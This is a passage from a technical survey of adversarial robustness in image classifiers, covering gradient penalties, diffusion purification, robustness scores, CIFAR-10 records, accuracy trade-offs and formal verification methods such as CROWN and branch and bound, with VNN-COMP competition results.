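The penalty measures only the slope of the loss at the image itself. The loss can be flat there and rise steeply two grey levels away, as in the single-step collapse. Overconfidence can also lower the penalty. Multiplying all the scores by 100, as in the earlier example of the digit 3, would reduce it to almost zero without changing any robust radius.

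Other penalties shrink the weight matrices, which lowers the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, an upper bound on the whole network's sensitivity. Engineers often discourage large weights anyway, to limit overfitting.

However, a smaller sensitivity bound does not necessarily mean a larger robust radius. ReLU units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. In a network with three layers of these units and no constant terms, halving every weight divides both the sensitivity bound and every margin by eight, so the labels and robust radii stay the same. A penalty helps only if it reduces sensitivity by a larger factor than it reduces the margins. With a strict limit on each layer, the bound can serve as a certificate, but a soft penalty usually leaves the product of the layers' bounds too large for that.

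### Cleaning the input

Purification modifies the input and leaves the classifier unchanged. DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022) adds enough random noise to an image to mask a small perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model before the classifier labels the result. The method needs no adversarial examples and is not limited to perturbations measured in one norm. However, it runs a slow generative model for every image, and too much noise also erases details that the classifier needs.

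Habibi and colleagues list DiffPure at 71.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a version of AutoAttack for randomised networks. Such figures are unreliable because purification combines a long computation with randomness, two of the features that masked gradients in the 2018 defences. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues (2025) found that the apparent robustness of diffusion purification collapsed once they computed gradients correctly and sampled enough random draws. A majority vote over several purified copies did not prevent this, and Xiao and colleagues confirmed the result independently.

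The number of runs in a test matters because an attacker may be able to try again. If a perturbed image fools the system in 20% of runs, a test with a single run has an 80% chance of missing the failure. An attacker who can submit the same image ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Scores that estimate a radius

Some heuristics estimate how stable a network already is without changing it. The best known is CLEVER (Weng et al., 2018), which is based on Lipschitz constants. If $g(x)$ is the correct class's score minus another class's score, and $g$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the input within distance $R$ of $x$, then no perturbation smaller than $\min(g(x)/L,\,R)$ can make the other class win.

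The true $L$ is hard to compute, so CLEVER estimates it:

1. Draw random points within distance $R$ of the image, in several hundred batches of about a thousand.
2. Compute the size of the gradient of $g$ at each point and keep the largest value in each batch.
3. Fit an extreme-value distribution to these maxima. Its upper endpoint is the estimate of $L$.
4. Divide $g(x)$ by the estimate, and take the smallest result over all the other classes.

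If $g(x)$ is 1.5 and the estimated $L$ is 3, the score is 0.5. This is a proved radius if $L$ really is 3, but if the sample missed a steeper slope, the radius that can be proved is smaller.

Goodfellow (2018) objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Gradient masking, which makes attacks fail, also makes CLEVER overestimate robustness. Suppose a network first rounds each pixel to one of a few levels. Its output is then flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. Randomly drawn points land on the flat parts, so the estimated $L$ is zero and the score reaches its maximum, even if a small change to the input would change the label. Weng and colleagues responded with an extension that replaces such operations with a smooth approximation, as attackers do. This handles known obstacles but does not produce a guarantee.

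Even without masking, steep regions can be so rare that random sampling misses them. The extreme-value fit is meant to estimate slopes steeper than those sampled, but it can do so only if the sampled slopes contain information about the steeper ones.

The Robustness Diagnostic Index, a newer score, compares the distances between classes with the distances within them in the network's last internal layer, without using perturbations. Talluri found that it ranked ten CIFAR-10 networks from a leaderboard of robust models much as AutoAttack did (a rank correlation of 0.82), in about a thirtieth of the time. An ordinary network may also separate its classes cleanly in that layer and still fail under attack, so this result supports using the index to compare robust networks, but not to tell robust networks from fragile ones.

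### The best results on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, and most comparisons use an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The early adversarially trained network that withstood the 2018 attacks kept 47% accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that by 2024 the best entry on the RobustBench leaderboard had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% on unperturbed images. Bunzel compiled the figures in July 2026 and found no later models on the leaderboard.

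Most of that record comes from scale. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) fitted scaling laws to adversarial training, formulas that predict accuracy under attack from the size of the network and the amount and quality of the data. The researchers used these formulas to choose a more efficient combination and trained a network that reached about 74%, three points above the previous best. The formulas also predict a plateau near 90%, and the researchers judged that large further gains from computing power alone would be impractical. They also showed people the attacked images that had fooled their network. Some of these images no longer matched their original labels, so the researchers estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too, which would make 100% the wrong target at this ε.

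The current record comes from MeanSparse (Amini and colleagues, 2024), which adds a small modification to this approach. It takes an adversarially trained network and replaces internal values close to their mean with the mean itself. This blocks some of the tiny variations that an attacker uses. It also flattens the function that a gradient attack follows, so an attack designed for this operation might lower the record figure.

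Two preprints from 2026 claim attacked accuracy above 76%, but neither result is directly comparable. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) replaces the final layer of trained networks with one that compares distances to typical members of each class. On the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, this raised attacked accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. The new layer computes some of its reference points from the other images in the batch, so an image's label can depend on them. Wang acknowledges that this obstructs gradients and uses his own attack protocol to compensate.

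Habibi and colleagues avoid adversarial training. Their network consists of coupled oscillators, whose states influence one another, and is first trained to predict one altered view of an image from another. Its accuracy was 76.6% under the randomised AutoAttack but fell to 70.6% on adversarial examples made on an ordinary network. The attack without access to the network was therefore more effective than the one with full access, which suggests masked gradients. The researchers say that stronger attacks may reduce the figure further. Changing the dimension of the oscillators from two to four cut accuracy under attack to 0.03%.

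| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 82.2% | 0.3% | Randomised AutoAttack |
| MeanSparse, the RobustBench record | 93.6% | 75.3% | AutoAttack |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, as released | 93.7% | 74.1% | Wang's protocol |
| The same with Wang's final layer | 91.9% | 76.4% | Wang's protocol |
| Oscillator network | 86.8% | 76.6% | Randomised AutoAttack |
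| The same | 86.8% | 70.6% | Examples from an ordinary network |

All the accuracies measured under attack are upper bounds on true robust accuracy. The oscillator network's true robust accuracy is at most about 70.6%, regardless of the other attack's result, so the leaderboard record still looks like the best-supported figure.

### What robustness costs in accuracy and in other norms

Papers on robust networks usually report ordinary accuracy but not that of a comparable network trained normally. Bunzel supplied the missing figure for 186 robust models on RobustBench. The table gives averages, with the gaps in percentage points.

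| Images and limit | Models | Ordinary accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Gap to similar architecture | Gap to best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 | −12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 | −29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 | −17.9 |

On CIFAR-10, robust training lowers ordinary accuracy by about eight points and raises accuracy under attack from almost zero to about 50%. Ordinary accuracy falls much more on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and only 600 images per class.

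The gap to a similar architecture is the better estimate of how much accuracy is lost through robust training itself, but it is rough. About half of the models had no exact match with a published figure, so Bunzel used a related network. For example, he compared the large WideResNet-70-16 with a smaller relative at 95.3%. The large network would probably exceed 95.3% with ordinary training, which suggests that robust training lowers its accuracy by more than this comparison shows. When only exact matches are used, the CIFAR-10 gap changes slightly, to −7.9, but the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to −14.0, based on ten models.

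A second drawback is that a network trained on perturbations of one shape can be less accurate on perturbations of another. Talluri tested ten CIFAR-10 networks, chosen for their ℓ∞ robustness, in several norms. Accuracy averaged over the norms was 12.3 points lower than under ℓ∞ alone, and accuracy in each network's worst norm was 23.5 points lower than under ℓ∞. The abstract gives 23.5 points as the difference between the average and worst case, but that difference is 11.2 points in the detailed results.

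ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all changes, usually did the most damage. This is what one would expect, since an ℓ1 limit of 10 lets an attacker turn ten input values from black to white, while training at ℓ∞ 8/255 never moves any value by more than 8 grey levels. The exact size of the drop means less, because it depends on the ε chosen for each norm and there is no natural exchange rate between them.

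### Is the accuracy cost unavoidable?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) describes a simple problem in which robustness and accuracy conflict. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak ones. Each weak feature is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by a small amount η towards the label. With 784 weak features and η = 3/28, or about 0.11, their average gives the right label 99.9% of the time.

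An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 2η can shift every weak feature past zero to the wrong side. A classifier that averages these features then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time, while one that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in this setting, any classifier with ordinary accuracy $1-\gamma$ has accuracy of at most $\gamma p/(1-p)$ under attack, where $p$ is the probability that the strong feature is right. With $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy is at most 19% accurate under attack.

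Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin give another argument, based on geometry. They consider points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, each labelled by whether it lies in the northern or southern half. With $n$ = 10,000, at least 99% of the points lie within 0.1 of the plane through the equator. That plane is the true boundary between the labels, so any accurate classifier has to change its answer close to nearly every point.

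Both arguments depend on where the data lie. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart the classes are in real image datasets. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images from different classes are 0.21 apart in ℓ∞, nearly seven times the usual ε of 0.031. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image therefore has a robust radius of at least 0.10 at every training image. They concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods rather than from the data, because these methods produce functions that are not smooth enough or do not generalise well enough.

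This shows that a function with both properties exists on the measured images, but not that anyone can learn one that also works on new images. The nearest-image classifier gets fewer than half of CIFAR-10's test images right. A finite collection can also look better separated than the full range of images it came from. The human test by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests this, since some perturbations within 8/255 had apparently changed what the picture showed.

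Results since 2019 suggest that at least part of the accuracy loss is avoidable. In Bunzel's figures for ImageNet, the average ordinary accuracy of newly published robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, while the best ordinary model's rose from 87.5% to 91.0%. The gap shrank from 25 points to 14, although better architectures account for some of this. Two of the 186 robust models each scored 0.4 points higher than their matched ordinary networks. Tsipras and colleagues are right that a trade-off can be unavoidable, but nobody has shown that one as large as the present gap is unavoidable on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

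### A theorem about fixed architectures

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025) prove in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* that for certain classification problems, any training method that fixes the number and width of the layers in advance yields a network that is either inaccurate or unstable. For the same problems, an accurate and stable network of another size exists. The result covers ReLU networks and adversarial training.

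The proof, already present in the first version by Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), uses an artificial data set. The label depends on the first input value, whose range is divided into stripes that alternate between class 0 and class 1 and get thinner towards zero. The second input value also reveals the label, since it is a tiny number δ for data points in class 1 and zero for those in class 0. A small network can multiply the second value by 1/δ and label every data point correctly. An attacker can then reverse the network's answers by adding δ to the second value or subtracting it.

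To withstand this, the network would have to use the stripes. But along a line, a ReLU network's output consists of straight pieces, and its layer widths limit their number. If the data contain many more stripes than that, the network must get some of them wrong, although a larger network could fit them all.

More exactly, let $N_1,\dots,N_{L-1}$ be the widths of the hidden layers. Suppose the training and validation sets together contain at least

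$$C\max\big\{p^{-3},\; q^{3/2}\,[(N_1+1)\cdots(N_{L-1}+1)]^{3/2}\big\}$$

points, where $C$ is a constant. Then, with probability above $1-p$, some network of this architecture labels all the data correctly, and yet every network of this architecture errs near at least $q$ of the points. One perturbation, smaller than any ε fixed beforehand and affecting at most two input values, is enough for all $q$.

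Bastounis and colleagues conclude that "there is no remedy within the standard DL [deep learning] framework". This follows for the problems they construct. Their theorem does not show that photographs contain predictive but fragile features, although the researchers point to experiments in which networks did rely on such features. It also does not establish how much accuracy a network would lose on CIFAR-10 by becoming more stable.

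The amount of data the theorem requires also grows very fast with depth. For $q$ = 1 and hidden layers of 100 units, the expression in the widths is about a million with two layers and about 10³⁰ with ten. The second figure is far larger than any data set, so the theorem does not apply to deep networks at realistic scale unless $C$ is extremely small.

The larger network is guaranteed to be correct only within a radius that shrinks with the fourth power of the number of data points. Ignoring constants, that radius is 10⁻²⁴ for a million points, compared with about 0.03 in the CIFAR-10 tests. The theorem therefore does not guarantee a network that is stable at the usual ε, even if its size can grow with the data. It does not rule one out either, and Bastounis and colleagues say that a different methodology might solve the problem.

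## How can a computer prove that no small perturbation changes the answer?

The theorem of Bastounis and colleagues concerns what training can achieve on specially constructed problems. An engineer with a trained network faces the narrower question of whether that network is stable at a particular input. Because the weights are fixed, the network is a long but explicit formula, and a program can calculate how far the margin can fall.

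For the correct class $y$ and a wrong class $j$, the quantity to study is

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \; F_y(x') - F_j(x').$$

The network is robust within ε if this minimum is positive for every wrong class, so a classifier with ten classes has nine minima to check. An attack gives only an upper bound on each minimum, while a proof needs the minimum itself or a lower bound.

Exact methods are complete, meaning that they always determine whether the minimum is positive if given enough time. Faster methods compute only a lower bound on the minimum, which may be too loose to prove anything. The best current verifiers achieve completeness by splitting the problem into many small pieces and applying fast bounds to each.

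### Every unit is either on or off

Exact methods rely on the ReLU being linear on each side of zero. A ReLU unit takes in a value $z$ and outputs $a = \max(z, 0)$. The unit is on if $z$ is positive and off if $z$ is negative. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the margin is a linear function of the input, and each state is a linear condition on the input. An ℓ∞ limit on the perturbation also consists of linear conditions, so finding the lowest margin becomes a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. The difficulty is that a network with 300 units has $2^{300}$ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

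Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) avoided trying them all with *Reluplex*, a satisfiability solver for ReLU networks. Such a solver looks for values that meet a list of constraints or shows that none exist. Here the constraints describe a counterexample, which is an input in the allowed region with a margin of zero or less. The search goes as follows:

1. Treat $z$ and $a$ as separate variables for every unit, and for the moment ignore the rule that connects them.
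2. Solve the remaining linear constraints with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. If they have no solution, this case contains no counterexample.
3. Find a unit that breaks the rule, for instance one with $z = -1$ and $a = 2$. Change one of the two values to repair it, then restore the linear constraints.
4. If the same unit keeps needing repair, split the problem into a case where it is on and a case where it is off.
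5. Stop with a counterexample if every unit obeys the rule, or with a proof if no case has a solution.

The saving comes from the fourth step, because the solver splits only on units that cause trouble.

A mixed-integer program expresses the same choice with a variable $d$ that can only be 0 or 1. Let $l$ and $u$ be a lower and an upper bound on $z$ across the whole allowed region. If $l < 0 < u$, four inequalities describe the unit exactly:

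$$a \ge 0,\qquad a \ge z,\qquad a \le u\,d,\qquad a \le z - l(1-d).$$

Setting $d = 1$ forces $a = z$, and setting $d = 0$ forces $a = 0$. If $l$ is positive or $u$ is negative, the unit is stable, meaning that it never changes state inside the region, and it needs no such variable. A unit that can be either on or off is unstable. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019) used this encoding, with carefully computed values of $l$ and $u$, to verify networks with more than 100,000 ReLU units. This was possible because most of the units were stable, so the solver had to determine relatively few values of $d$.

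### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

Katz and colleagues also proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a stated property. A problem is in the class NP if one can check a proposed solution quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in time polynomial in the instance's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

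The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In a 3-SAT puzzle, one has to choose yes or no for each variable so that every clause holds, where a clause might be "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$". Let 1 stand for yes and 0 for no. The unit $\max(x_2 - x_1 - x_3,\, 0)$ then equals 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. Let the output $y_1$ be 1 minus the sum of all such units, so that it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. Inputs such as 0.5 would be a loophole, so a second output, $y_2$, adds up

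$$\max(x_i, 0) - \max(2x_i - 1,\, 0)$$

over all the variables. Each term is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive in between. An input with $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$ therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and a verifier that was fast on all networks would solve all such puzzles fast.

The NP-completeness of verification concerns the worst case over all networks and properties. A network with $k$ unstable units takes at most $2^k$ linear programs for each wrong class. With ten unstable units that is 1,024, which is manageable no matter how many stable units the network has. Similarly, SAT solvers routinely handle large industrial problems even though 3-SAT is NP-complete.

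An annual contest now tests verifiers on these puzzles. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 100 random 3-SAT formulas, encoded in this way as ReLU networks with up to 100 inputs. Four tools settled all 100 within the limit of about 100 seconds per formula. Other tools had more difficulty proving that a formula has no solution. NNV and n2v found solutions to all 50 solvable formulas but proved none of the other 50 unsolvable. A counterexample is short and easy to check, but nobody knows a form of proof that is always short when no counterexample exists, and most theorists doubt that there is one.

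Approximation is also hard in general. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved that, unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, no fast algorithm can always estimate the smallest successful ℓ1 perturbation to within a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of units. Fast methods must therefore give loose estimates on some networks, though their estimates may be tight on the ones engineers care about.

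### Interval propagation

The cheapest lower bound follows a range of values through the network. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints $c$ and half-widths $r$, and the layer has weights $W$ and constants $b$, its outputs have

$$\text{midpoint } Wc + b, \qquad \text{half-width } |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU turns the range $[l, u]$ into $[\max(l,0), \max(u,0)]$. The whole calculation takes about as long as running the network twice.

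Interval arithmetic gives the exact range of each output of a single linear layer, but it introduces error at the next layer by treating these ranges as independent. Suppose two values both equal $x$, which lies between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2 because it allows one value to be 1 while the other is −1.

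In a real network, this means the interval bound ignores cancellation between effects. For example, if a network has a hidden layer of 100 units, no ReLUs, and weights of equal size but random signs, an input pixel affects an output along 100 paths, which mostly cancel. The interval bound adds up their absolute values instead, so it is about 12 times too wide for that pixel. Further layers multiply the error. On an ordinary deep network, the final range is usually far too wide to prove anything, although engineers can train networks for which it is narrow enough.

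### Lines instead of intervals

A better bound keeps track of how each unit depends on its input. The exact graph of a ReLU between $l$ and $u$ has a corner at zero, which makes the problem hard. Ehlers (2017) replaced the graph with the smallest convex shape that contains it, a triangle with three sides:

$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

This is a relaxation, meaning a simpler problem whose solutions include all those of the original. Its minimum can't be higher than the true minimum, so a positive result is still a proof. Letting $d$ be any number from 0 to 1 in the mixed-integer program gives the same triangle.

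For $l = -2$ and $u = 4$, the upper side is $a \le \tfrac{2}{3}(z+2)$. At $z = 0$, the actual unit outputs 0, while the triangle allows any value up to 1.33. Tightening the bounds to −1 and 2 reduces this maximum error to 0.67 and the triangle's area to a quarter. Tight bounds in the early layers therefore matter a great deal for later layers.

A linear program with a triangle for every unstable unit is far easier than the exact problem, but it is still slow for a large network, particularly if one also solves linear programs to obtain each $l$ and $u$. CROWN, which Huan Zhang, Weng and colleagues published in 2018, avoids the linear program. It keeps just one line below each unstable ReLU and one above it:

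$$\alpha z \;\le\; a \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The calculation then runs backwards from the margin to the input:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs $a$.
2. Where the weight is positive, a lower bound on the margin needs a lower bound on $a$, so replace $a$ with $\alpha z$. Where the weight is negative, replace $a$ with the upper line. In the example above, a term $-3a$ becomes $-2z - 4$.
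3. Each $z$ is a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, so substitute that function and collect terms. Effects that cancel in the network now largely cancel in the bound too.
4. Repeat for each earlier layer until only the input remains.

The result is a linear function that lies below the margin everywhere in the allowed region:

$$m(x') \ge \tilde w \cdot x' + \tilde b.$$

The linear bound's lowest value under an ℓ∞ limit is $\tilde w \cdot x + \tilde b - \varepsilon \sum_i |\tilde w_i|$, by the same reasoning that gave the exact radius of a linear classifier. CROWN in effect finds a linear classifier that is at least as easy to fool as the network and certifies that instead. It computes $l$ and $u$ for each hidden unit by running the same procedure on the layers before it.

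The slope $\alpha$ can take any value between 0 and 1. CROWN sets it to 1 if $u$ is larger than $-l$ and to 0 otherwise, which makes the gap between the lines small for each unit but doesn't necessarily give the best final bound. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) instead improve all the slopes by gradient ascent on that bound, a method known as α-CROWN. The result is valid even if the optimisation fails, since every slope in this range gives a true lower bound. A poor search for slopes only makes the network look less robust than it is, whereas a poor search in adversarial training makes it look more robust.

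### The convex barrier

By 2019 there were many such methods. Some worked with the triangles directly, and others used the dual problem, a reformulation of a linear program in which every candidate solution gives a valid bound. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that all these methods fit one framework. For ReLU networks, no method that relaxes one unit at a time can give a better bound than the exact solution of the linear program with triangles, using the best $l$ and $u$ that such linear programs can supply.

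They then solved the relaxation exactly, which gives the best bound any method of this type can achieve, in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that took more than 22 years of processor time. The exact solution closed little of the gap between the existing fast bounds and the results of PGD attacks, so better algorithms for the same relaxation could not help much.

The reason is that each triangle describes one unit accurately but ignores the others. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1, and consider two units that output $\max(x_1 + x_2, 0)$ and $\max(x_1 - x_2, 0)$. Their sum never exceeds 2. Each unit receives an input $z$ between −2 and 2, so its triangle allows outputs up to $(z+2)/2$. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, both units output 1, but the triangles allow 1.5 each, for a sum of 3. Each triangle is correct for its own unit, and the error appears only when the outputs are added.

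Several later methods get past the barrier by relaxing several variables together. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019) computed joint constraints for small groups of units, which in this example would include that the sum is at most 2. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) still treated each unit separately but described its output in terms of all the values that feed into it, rather than only their weighted sum $z$. This gives a tighter shape with a very large number of sides, so the algorithm generates only the sides it needs. Both approaches tighten the bound but require more computation for each one, and neither makes it exact for every network.

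### Branch and bound

One can also go back to the on-or-off choice, but make it for only a few units at a time. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2018) pointed out that Reluplex and other complete verifiers already followed this general scheme, which optimisation researchers call branch and bound:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole region. If it is positive, stop with a proof.
2. Otherwise pick an unstable unit and create two subproblems, one with the unit on and one with it off.
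3. Compute a lower bound for each. Discard any subproblem whose bound is positive.
4. Split the remaining subproblems again. Stop with a proof when none are left, or with a counterexample as soon as a search finds one.

Suppose the first bound is −0.3. Splitting on one unit gives a bound of 0.2 when the unit is on and −0.1 when it is off. The on case is proved because its bound is positive. Splitting the off case on a second unit gives 0.05 and 0.1, so the proof is complete after two splits, even if the network has hundreds of other unstable units.

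Each split removes one triangle, because a unit in a known state is linear. It also narrows the ranges of other units, some of which become stable. After enough splits, no triangles are left and the linear program gives the exact minimum, so the method is complete. In the worst case it has to examine every combination of states, as expected for an NP-complete problem, but a good bound rules out most of them in large groups.

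The speed of modern verifiers comes from using CROWN-style bounds for the subproblems. A plain backward pass cannot take full account of the condition that a split imposes, for instance that $z \ge 0$ for a unit in the "on" case. Shiqi Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) solved this in β-CROWN with a multiplier $\beta \ge 0$. Whenever $z \ge 0$,

$$m \ge m - \beta z,$$

so a lower bound on the right-hand side is also a lower bound on the margin, for any β. The program improves β by gradient ascent together with the slopes α. At their best values, and for given $l$ and $u$, the result equals that of the full linear program with the split conditions included. Unlike a linear programming solver, though, it consists of matrix operations that a graphics processor can run on thousands of subproblems at once.

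A verifier can also reuse results from cases it has finished. Suppose it proves that no counterexample exists when units 4 and 9 are on and unit 17 is off. The inequality $d_4 + d_9 - d_{17} \le 1$, written in the variables $d$ of the mixed-integer program, excludes exactly this combination from every other subproblem. Such an inequality, called a cutting plane, links several units, so it is not subject to the single-neuron barrier. NeuralSAT, another verifier, records similar facts as logical clauses, a technique from solvers for logic puzzles.

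The choice between strong bounds and many splits is not settled. According to *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, joint relaxations capture dependencies between units but are not complete on their own, while branching on fast, loose bounds becomes less effective as networks grow. The paper proposes a verifier that combines joint relaxations with branching.

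For networks with very few inputs, a verifier can split the input region instead of the units. Halving each of five input ranges gives 32 smaller boxes. Halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a small colour photograph would give $2^{3072}$ boxes, so verifiers for image networks split on units.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The longest-running test in the field comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace a large lookup table in the system. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. Its five inputs describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

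Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires that the advice not be "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Most of the properties cover a range of flight situations rather than a small perturbation of one input, but the mathematical task is still to prove an inequality between outputs for every input in a box. Researchers check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems.

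In the original tests, a problem took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per problem. Three tools settled all 186 problems within that limit, proving 139 and refuting 47. One of them, PyRAT, proved each of the first 45 in under three seconds.

Hardware explains part of this, because all three tools ran on a machine with a modern graphics processor. It can't explain all of it, since a verifier called nnenum proved all 139 true properties on ordinary processors, although it had 64 virtual cores. A baseline called SuperSimple indicates how much branching contributes, because it doesn't branch. It runs a PGD attack, then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, and stops if neither settles the problem. It settled 92 of the 186 problems, about half.

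Developers have also had almost a decade to tune their tools on these networks, so the speed-up may not carry over to networks they have not seen. The result shows that complete verification of a 300-unit controller with five inputs is now routine.

### Where verifiers stand

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines the methods above. It settled 2,575 problems in the regular track, proving 1,493 properties and refuting 1,082. NeuralSAT came second with 2,437 and PyRAT third with 2,092.

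The organisers presented the next results in Lisbon in July 2026. The regular track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 problems, and α,β-CROWN won again. The rules give ten points for a correct proof or counterexample, subtract 150 for a wrong answer, and weight all benchmarks equally.

| Tool | Place | Properties proved | Properties refuted | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% |
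| Vibecheck | 2 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,639 | 998 | 78% |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 544 | 1,007 | 46% |

The 2025 track had only 16 benchmarks, so the rise from 2,575 to 3,164 settled problems does not measure progress. Ladner and colleagues suggest that future contests include problems designed for year-to-year comparison. Comparing tools within 2026 is more informative. SuperSimple refuted 85% as many properties as the winner but proved only 27% as many. Simple tools thus already find counterexamples well, and a sophisticated verifier's advantage is mostly in proving properties.

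The runner-up, Vibecheck, was a new verifier that two researchers produced in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent. The organisers rejected none of its answers in the regular track. They rejected one from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, so even leading verifiers can return wrong verdicts.

### How large a network can a verifier handle?

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN on six of the 2026 benchmarks.

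| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| 3-SAT formulas | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
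| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network is the only image classifier in the table with no unsettled problems, but its benchmark contains just 18 problems, and some of them allow only one pixel to change. A small region leaves most units stable, so a proof can be easy even in a very large network.

The hardest networks in the table are vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Transformers multiply internal values together and use exponentials, and both operations are harder to enclose between two lines than a ReLU. The winner left 77 of 200 problems open, even though these networks have only two or three layers, their designers had simplified them for verification, and ε was 1/255. ACT, a tool that finished tenth, reported proofs for all 200, but this is weak evidence that the proofs are correct. The designers had removed the images on which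 a strong attack succeeded, so the benchmark was unlikely to expose a false proof, and the organisers rejected ten of ACT's answers elsewhere.

None of these rows gives a certified accuracy. To keep the problems difficult, the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude images that plain CROWN could verify, so a verifier would settle a larger share of ordinary test images than of the benchmark images.

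Even the form of a network matters, apart from the function it computes. A unit that is always on simply passes on $z$. One can replace it with two units, since

$$z = t + \max(z - t,\, 0) - \max(t - z,\, 0),$$

and if $t$ lies inside the range of $z$, both new units are unstable. The network gives the same answers and has the same robust radii, but a verifier has more cases to consider. ReluSplitter, a program by Li and Nguyen, generates test problems by making stable units unstable in an equivalent network. The two leading tools settled all 120 problems in its benchmark, while SuperSimple settled 52.

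Some problems remain undecided even for networks trained to be verifiable. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems. It left 2,994 (5%) undecided. For one wide CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, the share was 14%. Doubling the time limit would probably settle only some of these, because each additional unit the verifier has to split can double the number of subproblems.

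Memory also becomes a limit for larger networks. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, by Duong and colleagues, addresses this with CoVeNN, a program that cuts a network into consecutive parts. It first proves that the outputs of one part stay within some set, then assumes this when it verifies the next part. If the set is too large for the final proof to succeed, the program refines it and tries again. On 140 properties of seven networks, CoVeNN verified nearly seven times as many as existing verifiers. Like interval propagation, the approach can lose information about how values depend on each other, because later parts use only the dependencies that the set at each cut describes.

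## How are networks built so that a proof is cheap?

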